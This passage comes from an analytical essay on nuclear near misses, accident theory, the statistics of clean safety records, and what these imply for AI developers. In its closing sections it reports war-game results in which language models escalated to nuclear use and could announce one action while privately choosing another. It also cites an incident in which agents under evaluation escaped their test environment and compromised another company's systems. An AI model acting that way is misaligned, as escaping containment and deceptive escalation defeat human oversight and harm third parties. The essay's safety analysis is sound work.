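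Vadim Orlov, who led the submarine's radio intercept team, gave the most famous account, which appears in Mozgovoi's *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots* (2002). In it the captain, Valentin Savitsky, loses his temper and shouts, "We're going to blast them now!" He calms down after consulting the political officer and Vasily Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine brigade, and decides to surface. Popular retellings have turned this into a vote in which Arkhipov alone refused.

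Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another submarine in the brigade, said the dangerous moment came after B-59 surfaced. In his account, American searchlights and gunfire convinced Savitsky that war had begun. Savitsky called for an urgent dive and for the nuclear torpedo, but a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the stairway. Arkhipov, still on the conning tower, saw that the Americans were signalling rather than attacking, and called Savitsky back. The order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

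Neither Orlov nor Ketov saw what happened on the tower. Savitsky had died by 1997, when Arkhipov gave his only known public account. Arkhipov described planes firing past the submarine and said the captain could have dived and mistaken the firing for war, but he did not mention intervening himself. The commanders' draft report from December 1962 omits the incident, which the National Security Archive takes as a sign that the commanders meant to keep it secret.

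Two other officers aboard, Anatoly Leonenko and Viktor Mikhailov, also left accounts. Peace News points out that both agree with Orlov that Savitsky ordered the crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo while the submarine was still submerged. The three accounts therefore support the claim that he at least considered using it. They differ on when this happened and how far the preparations went, and they do not establish that Arkhipov had, or needed, a formal veto.

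### Able Archer 83 and the Norwegian rocket

In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in which commanders rehearsed the use of nuclear weapons. A secret American review from 1990, described in The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015), concluded that the United States may inadvertently have put relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger". The National Security Archive's *Able Archer War Scare "Potentially Disastrous"* (2021) describes intelligence, published that year, indicating that part of the Soviet air force had prepared for immediate use of nuclear weapons. *The War Scare That Wasn't* (Miles, 2020) draws on archives from former Warsaw Pact countries and sides with historians who argue that Soviet leaders never believed the exercise was cover for an attack and never considered striking first. The air force's preparations are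 compatible with that view, since an air force can go on alert without its government expecting war.

On 25 January 1995 Russian radar operators detected a Norwegian research rocket and thought it might be a missile from an American submarine. Norway had announced the launch, but the operators had not received the notice. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Some writers rank this among the closest calls of the nuclear age. Sceptics answer that a single rocket, at a time of good relations, gave Russia little reason to fire, and that using the briefcase to open a communication channel falls far short of ordering a launch.

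### Testing the case for a human veto

Opponents of automated launch rely heavily on the cases of Petrov and Arkhipov. Petrov knew what a real attack should look like, and Arkhipov, if Ketov is right, could see what the American ships were doing. A machine programmed to launch on the satellite's report would have had neither piece of information.

This is a strong argument against a machine that acts on a single sensor, but a better design would avoid some of the same mistakes. Officers recognized the NORAD alarms as false by comparing the displays with the satellites and radars, and software could make that comparison in less than a second, without ordering bomber crews to start their engines. After 1983 the Soviet Union added a satellite that watched the American missile fields from a different angle, which probably did more to prevent a repetition than finding another officer like Petrov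 would have. People are most useful against faults that the designers did not foresee, such as test data on a live display.

People also made errors. The danger aboard B-59 came from a tired and frightened captain who misread what he saw and heard, not from a failed sensor. At NORAD, people had chosen to run tests on the live system.

The famous cases are also a selected sample. An officer may become famous for dismissing a false alarm, but not for passing it on to a general who then dismisses it. Nobody can tell from such stories how often human judgement succeeds, a rate that matters for estimating the probability of nuclear war from near misses. According to the National Security Archive's summary of his criticism, the political scientist Scott Sagan also argues that the 1979 and 1980 alarms could have gone worse if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a serious crisis.

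The cases support Maas's doubts about meaningful human control more than they support a general faith in people. The officers who judged the alarms correctly had some independent information, enough time to use it, and a willingness to doubt the warning system. Petrov then faced an investigation that he believed was meant to make him the scapegoat.

### Perimeter and a proposed American counterpart

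Soviet leaders feared that an American first strike might kill them before they could order retaliation. In the 1980s their engineers built Perimeter, often called the "Dead Hand". The National Security Archive describes it as semi-automatic. If the system lost contact with the political and military leadership and nuclear bombs were exploding, a few officers deep in a bunker could launch command rockets, which would fly over the country and transmit launch orders to the missiles in their silos.

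The crew is a weak human element because its members would have had no superior to ask and little information beyond what the system gave them. Bruce Blair was uneasy when he learned that so few people held launch orders with so much automation around them. Russia has released little about how the system developed, so any description of it is provisional.

Perimeter might still have made a launch on false warning less likely. Leaders who expect retaliation even if they die have less reason to fire before they are certain of an attack. Perimeter also required explosions, so a satellite error like the one Petrov faced would not have met its conditions.

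In 2019 two American deterrence specialists, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, argued in War on the Rocks that the United States might need a "dead hand" of its own. They feared that hypersonic and stealthy missiles would leave a president too little time to respond. One of their options was an AI system that would detect an attack, decide and direct the nuclear forces, using responses chosen beforehand. If such a system acted on warning rather than on explosions, it would be exposed to the same errors that appeared at NORAD. Its designers could require several sensors to agree, but they would have almost no data from real nuclear attacks to test it on.

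### Pledges, and AI before the decision

Governments have mostly rejected automated launch in their public statements. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping jointly affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. A US defence law for 2025 also calls for keeping a human in the loop. In June 2026, AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* still cited both as limits on automation, but acknowledged that governments can change or ignore laws. The US–China statement is a political commitment rather than a treaty, and it gives neither country a way to inspect the other's command system.

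A promise to leave the final decision to a human also doesn't cover the earlier steps. AI could interpret the sensor data, estimate an enemy's intentions or draft the options that a president sees, and a human would still formally decide. Podvig asks readers to imagine the officers of June 1980 receiving a polished assessment from an AI system instead of a row of numbers. Calling NORAD might not have helped if nobody there knew how the system had reached its conclusion.

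AI Frontiers agrees that the danger lies with human decisions, but dismisses the idea that leaders would blindly follow an AI adviser, because politicians trust their own judgement too much. It worries about arms racing, deception and faulty analysis that mislead leaders, and AI-guided weapons that could cut the time for a decision to a few minutes. Politicians' trust in their own judgement could plausibly stop them from following an explicit recommendation to launch. It is less reassuring for a warning display, since the duty officers of 1980 reacted to false numbers even while doubting them.

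*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), a study from King's College London, provides some evidence on how AI advisers might behave. Three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games. In each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Their choices ranged from surrender to full nuclear war. Nuclear-level moves also had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of an "accident" that would make the action more extreme, and only the player responsible would know it was unintended.

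At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Players reached full strategic nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two times accidents pushed GPT-5.2 beyond the already extreme actions it had selected.

No humans played, so these results do not support the claim in some headlines that AI is more warlike than people. The rules also often rewarded aggression, because they gave territory to whichever side escalated further. Payne does cite an earlier experiment in which language models were more aggressive than human national security experts in a simulated US–China crisis. He adds that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions, and thinks they are more likely to be used for assessing escalation and for crisis communication.

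The most worrying result for the use of models as advisers is how much GPT-5.2 changed under time pressure. It crossed the threshold of tactical nuclear use in 17 per cent of games without a deadline and in every game with one. Deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate their effect from that of the scenarios' other features. But a real missile warning leaves only minutes to decide, and a model that had seemed restrained in tests without a deadline might give very different advice.

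## Why safeguards fail, and what survival proves

Broken switches and failing chips explain particular accidents, but they don't show whether better-run organisations could have avoided them or whether some accidents will happen however well people manage the system. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Sagan studied that question using formerly classified records of American nuclear forces and two theories from the study of organisations.

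### Two theories of accidents

Charles Perrow developed normal accident theory after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The theory concerns systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. Interactive complexity means that parts can affect each other in ways operators neither expect nor quickly understand. Tight coupling means that a change in one part rapidly alters others, leaving little time to intervene. In such systems, small failures can combine into an accident nobody foresaw, even if each has its own backup. These accidents are "normal" in the sense that they follow from the system's design, though they may be very rare.

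Perrow also argues that extra safeguards add complexity and can themselves cause accidents. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) gives the example of the Fermi reactor in Michigan. In 1966 a piece of zirconium, installed as an extra safety feature, broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted.

Researchers at Berkeley around the political scientist Todd La Porte developed high reliability theory after noticing that some hazardous organisations did much better than Perrow's argument would suggest. *The legacy of the theory of high reliability organizations* (Bourrier, 2011) reports that they studied air traffic control, a power company and two aircraft carriers, and spent five to ten days at a time at sea learning the crews' jobs.

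*High reliability organizations*, an essay on industrial safety, lists the features Sagan drew from research on such organisations. Leaders put safety first, and independent channels back each other up. The people closest to a danger have the authority to respond. Recruitment and constant training maintain a safety culture, and staff learn from accidents, near misses and simulations. The theory assumes that a good organisation can make up for the weaknesses of individuals, including their imperfect rationality.

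Sagan chose nuclear weapons because they should have been a favourable case for the optimists. American leaders badly wanted to avoid an accidental war, the armed forces trained and disciplined their people intensively, and there had never been an accidental nuclear detonation. Finding normal accidents even under these conditions would be strong evidence for Perrow's theory.

### The bomber over Thule

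In the 1960s the United States relied on a radar at Thule, in Greenland, for early warning of Soviet missiles. The Strategic Air Command feared that an attack might begin by destroying that radar. If Thule went silent, headquarters would need to know whether the base had been destroyed or only the communications link had failed. On 24 November 1961, according to the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, the command lost all its links to NORAD and to the three missile-warning radar sites at once.

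The command responded by keeping a B-52 circling over Thule so that its crew could report what they saw below. Kristensen (2004) notes in *The Airborne Alert Program Over Greenland* that this aircraft also carried nuclear bombs. On 21 January 1968, foam cushions that a pilot had put on a heating vent caught fire. The crew tried to make an emergency landing at Thule, but lost electrical power and abandoned the aircraft directly above the base. The empty bomber flew on, turned round and hit the sea ice about seven and a half miles away. The conventional explosives in its four hydrogen bombs went off and scattered radioactive material.

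Arms Control Wonk's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2009) explains why Sagan gave this crash so much weight. If the B-52 had hit the radar, headquarters would have lost the radar and the observer together, as it would have expected in a Soviet attack. The bomber was meant to provide an independent check, but its position meant that one accident could disable both sources. An engineer reviewing the warning system would have had no obvious reason to consider the cushions in a bomber's cabin.

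Nobody can say how near this came to causing a war. The crew left a burning aircraft right above the base, so a crash onto the radar was a real possibility. But headquarters could still have checked two other radar sites, and a president would have had to order retaliation. The case is good evidence that a safeguard can produce a false sign of attack, but weaker evidence that anyone would have acted on it.

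Secrecy made the danger harder to notice. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had proposed ending the alert flights in 1966, and a compromise reduced them to four bombers a day. The Strategic Air Command kept assigning one of the four to Thule without telling civilian officials, because it believed they had no "need to know". The day after the crash, it ordered the nuclear weapons removed from its alert aircraft. Kristensen reports that by December 1969 the monitoring flights also stayed out of Greenland's airspace.

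Sagan calls this kind of failure the "problem of redundancy problem". Backups add complexity, and they can also make people careless, as he explains in *On the Brink*, his review of Schlosser's book for The American Scholar. In August 2007, ground crews in North Dakota mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a B-52, which then flew to Louisiana. Nobody double-checked the missiles because everyone assumed someone else would.

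The argument has limits. Sagan has applied it to guards at nuclear plants, but Bunn replies in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job* that it proves only that planners must think carefully about numbers, and that more guards might still bring a substantial benefit. Similarly, the Thule case is a reason to put the observer somewhere else, not necessarily to have no observer.

### Sagan's verdict and the replies

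Sagan mostly sides with Perrow. He attributes the military's problems to inherent limits of organisational safety rather than to incompetence, because he thinks no organisation could fully meet the always/never demand. In a closing passage quoted in Milan's *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, he writes that the military did its job "with less success than we knew" but with more than anyone should reasonably have expected.

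La Porte replied in 1994 that he had never meant to compete with Perrow. His group, as Bourrier explains, had picked organisations for their outstanding records and was not offering managers a recipe. The two theories are hard to test against each other. A long clean record does not refute Perrow, because normal accidents may be rare and he applied the term so strictly that he excluded even Chernobyl. High reliability theorists can answer any disaster by saying that the organisation was not highly reliable.

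Dulac and colleagues criticise both sides. They point out that air traffic control is safe largely because its designers divided the sky into separate sectors and kept aircraft far apart. This makes it loosely coupled, so its success fits Perrow's diagnosis. But they reject his conclusion that accidents are inevitable, because redundancy is the only engineering remedy he considers. Engineers can also simplify a system, loosen its coupling or remove the hazard. The Strategic Air Command removed the hazard in 1968, when it took nuclear weapons off its airborne alert bombers.

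### What a clean record can show

Optimists can reply to Sagan that no accident has caused a nuclear explosion and no false alarm has started a nuclear war. How strongly this record supports them depends on how many opportunities for disaster there were.

If each of the 32 official American accidents had the same probability *p* of causing a nuclear detonation, and the outcomes were independent, the probability of no detonation in all 32 would be (1 − *p*)³². This falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 9 per cent, so at the usual 95 per cent confidence level the record rules out only values of *p* above that. The Pentagon's design limit of one in a million is some 90,000 times lower, and 32 accidents are far too few to confirm that the weapons met it.

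The upper bound also depends on which accidents are counted. If only 16 of the 32 could have caused a nuclear explosion, as Schlosser says, it rises to 17 per cent. If all 1,000 or so events on the longer Pentagon list are included, it drops to 0.3 per cent, but many of those events were trivial.

A clean record also does little to distinguish a safe weapon from a fairly dangerous one. If each accident had a 1 per cent chance of causing a detonation, 32 accidents would still pass without a detonation 72 per cent of the time, compared with almost always if the chance were one in a million. A clean record is therefore only about 1.4 times as likely with the safer weapon.

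The assumptions behind these figures are generous, since weapon designs changed between 1950 and 1980 and two bombs in the same crash do not fail independently. The 9 per cent bound therefore describes a mix of old weapons and is a poor guide to today's.

The same method works for accidental war if we count years instead of accidents. If the risk were 1 per cent a year, the chance of avoiding accidental war for the 81 years from 1945 to 2026 would be 0.99⁸¹, or about 44 per cent.

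| Assumed yearly risk of accidental nuclear war | Chance of 81 years without one |
|---|---|
| 0.05% | 96% |
| 0.5% | 67% |
| 1% | 44% |
| 2% | 19% |
| 5% | 2% |

Eight decades of survival are strong evidence against a 5 per cent yearly risk of nuclear war, but very weak evidence against a 1 per cent risk. A 1 per cent yearly risk would still be alarming, because it implies a better than even chance of war over the next 81 years.

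This calculation assumes that the risk is the same every year and that the years are independent. The real risk was surely much higher in October 1962 than in a calm year, and before 1949 only one country had nuclear weapons. Because technology and politics change, the past average may also be a poor guide to the future. A run of quiet years is weak evidence of how warning systems and officers would perform in the next crisis.

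Some analysts estimate the risk from its causes instead. One preliminary analysis, described in the Federation of American Scientists' *Acceptable Nuclear Risks*, puts the risk of full-scale nuclear war at 100 to perhaps 1,000 times a proposed "acceptable" level of 0.0005 per cent a year, or 0.05 to 0.5 per cent a year. The estimate covers war from all causes, so the risk from accidents and false alarms alone would be smaller. As the table shows, survival until now would be unsurprising anywhere in that range, so we cannot tell from history which end is closer to the truth.

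### The anthropic shadow

A clean record may also be misleading because people can only study a history that someone survived. The worst catastrophes may therefore be missing from every available record. This proposed bias is called the anthropic shadow.

*Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) uses a simple model to show how survival can bias estimates of risk. Let *P* be the probability that a catastrophe happens, and *Q* the probability that humans survive it. If it does not happen, they are certain to survive. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that survivors will find a catastrophe in their past is *PQ* / (*PQ* + 1 − *P*). If *P* is 50 per cent and *Q* is 10 per cent, this is only about 9 per cent, so survivors who estimated the risk from past frequency would underestimate it more than fivefold. If *Q* is 100 per cent, the formula gives *P* and there is no bias.

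Critics can accept this arithmetic and still hold that survival is evidence about the risk. A prisoner who lives through a firing squad of expert marksmen could not have observed his own death, but he has good reason to suspect that they meant to miss. Similarly, someone alive in 1945 might have wondered whether the yearly risk of a war that killed everyone was 1 per cent or 0.1 per cent. The chance of surviving to 2026 is 44 per cent at the higher risk and 92 per cent at the lower, so survival should shift that person's odds towards the lower figure by a factor of about two. On this view, the anthropic shadow gives no reason to adjust the ordinary calculation.

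The disagreement is about whether to treat survival as something that might not have happened or as a condition for asking the question. *How to Select Observers* (2020), which is not about nuclear war, argues that the answer in such puzzles depends on how the observer was selected. If someone first picks a world that survived and then questions one of its inhabitants, the answer "we survived" is guaranteed. But people looking back on the Cold War seem more like observers who lived through the danger with no guarantee that they would survive.

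Another approach is to look for evidence that could not have been distorted by our survival. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* does this for events that could destroy the Earth, using the date the planet formed. If such events were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early, because later planets would seldom last long enough to produce observers. For nuclear risk, the closest equivalents are probably component tests and the failure rates of warning equipment.

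The bias could matter only for a global war, and perhaps not much even then, since many people might survive a nuclear war to record it. It has almost no bearing on accidental detonations. If the bomb at Goldsboro had exploded, it would have devastated part of North Carolina, but billions of people would have survived. *Q* would have been practically 100 per cent unless the explosion had set off a global war. The absence of accidental detonations is therefore real evidence, though 32 accidents are too few for it to prove much.

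### Near misses as successes

Optimists can also read the near misses as evidence that safeguards work, since something stopped each one. Safety engineers add layers of protection because they expect individual layers to fail. By this reasoning, a long list of accidents without a nuclear detonation suggests that the layered protection worked. The Nautilus Institute's *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* credits past American nuclear command systems with a high level of reliability and safety.

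The best way to judge this reading is to ask what prevented disaster in each case. The cross-checks that exposed the NORAD alarms worked as designed. At Goldsboro, the last real barrier held. Petrov's scepticism was a personal judgement, and another officer might have reasoned differently. At Thule, no safeguard kept the falling bomber away from the radar.

The near misses therefore support both theories to some extent. Some checks worked as planned, while others failed and chance prevented a worse outcome. Counting every near miss as a success would put the Thule crash in the same category as the NORAD cross-checks, but only the cross-checks give a reason to expect the same outcome next time.

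High reliability theory also predicts that organisations will learn from such events, but the record is poor. The Air Force kept flying armed alert missions for seven years after Goldsboro and two years after Palomares.

### From nuclear forces to AI developers

None of these percentages applies to AI. Dulac and colleagues argue that a meaningful accident rate refers to a particular activity over a common period of operation. A day of an AI agent's operation has little in common with a bomber crash or a year of nuclear deterrence.

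The statistical method is still useful. A developer whose agent completes 10,000 tasks without a serious failure can conclude, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. This holds only for the same model doing similar tasks under similar conditions, so the developer has to start a new count after changing the model or giving it new tools.

The nuclear record may be a better guide to how organisations come to misjudge their own risks. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) applies a concept that the sociologist Diane Vaughan developed in her study of the space shuttle *Challenger*. NASA's engineers had seen hot gas erode the seals in the shuttle's boosters on earlier flights. Because each flight returned safely, the damage gradually came to seem acceptable, without anyone needing to be reckless or dishonest.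 In 1986 a seal failed and seven astronauts died.

Barkett and colleagues find four causes of such drift in AI companies, and all of them have parallels in nuclear history:

- Production pressure: competition between companies, and between the United States and China, forces those who urge caution to prove their case. The US Army similarly resisted a safety switch that might have turned a warhead into a dud.
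- False assurance from past success: when a model causes no disaster after release, developers take this as proof that their tests were adequate. Defence officials drew the same conclusion from the lack of accidental detonations.
- Structural secrecy: safety findings may never reach the people who decide on a release. The Air Force stopped reporting all its accidents to Sandia and hid the Thule flights from civilian officials.
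- Weak independent oversight: AI companies largely write, run and enforce their own safety tests. The Strategic Air Command had comparable freedom over Thule.

These parallels make the argument more plausible, because the paper relies on *Challenger*, Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes and does not examine nuclear weapons. But all these cases became famous because something went badly wrong. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that their cases show how drift works, not how often it ends in disaster. They also cite a review of 33 studies that found normalised deviance in every industry it covered, including aviation and rail. If drift is nearly universal and disasters are rare, the presence of drift is a weak predictor of disaster.

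There is less direct evidence from AI companies. Safety researchers have resigned in protest, and companies have rewritten their safety policies, but Barkett and colleagues concede that the same facts would fit organisations that are learning under difficult conditions. They suggest checking whether policy changes follow new safety findings or competitors' moves, but don't do this themselves. They also cite a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents under evaluation escaped their test environment and compromised another company's systems. The incident clearly shows that a safeguard failed, but calling it normalised deviance would also require evidence that staff had seen similar warning signs before and grown used to them.

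AI companies have some of the features that high reliability theorists look for. They employ large safety teams and publish research on how their systems might fail, and Barkett and colleagues judge the field more aware of its risks than NASA or Boeing were at a comparable stage. But the organisations that the Berkeley researchers studied also had stable technology and, by the researchers' account, knew almost everything technical about what they were doing. The researchers never considered NASA a high reliability organisation. AI developers are even further from meeting those conditions, since they replace their models every few months and cannot verify that a model that behaves safely in tests will do so in use.

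This makes loosening the coupling, the remedy Dulac and colleagues prefer, more promising for AI than an appeal to safety culture alone. A developer can do this by limiting which systems an agent can reach and by adding delays before irreversible actions. Barkett and colleagues would also require positive evidence that a model is safe before each wider stage of use, and the people who can halt it would not report to the managers who want to ship it.
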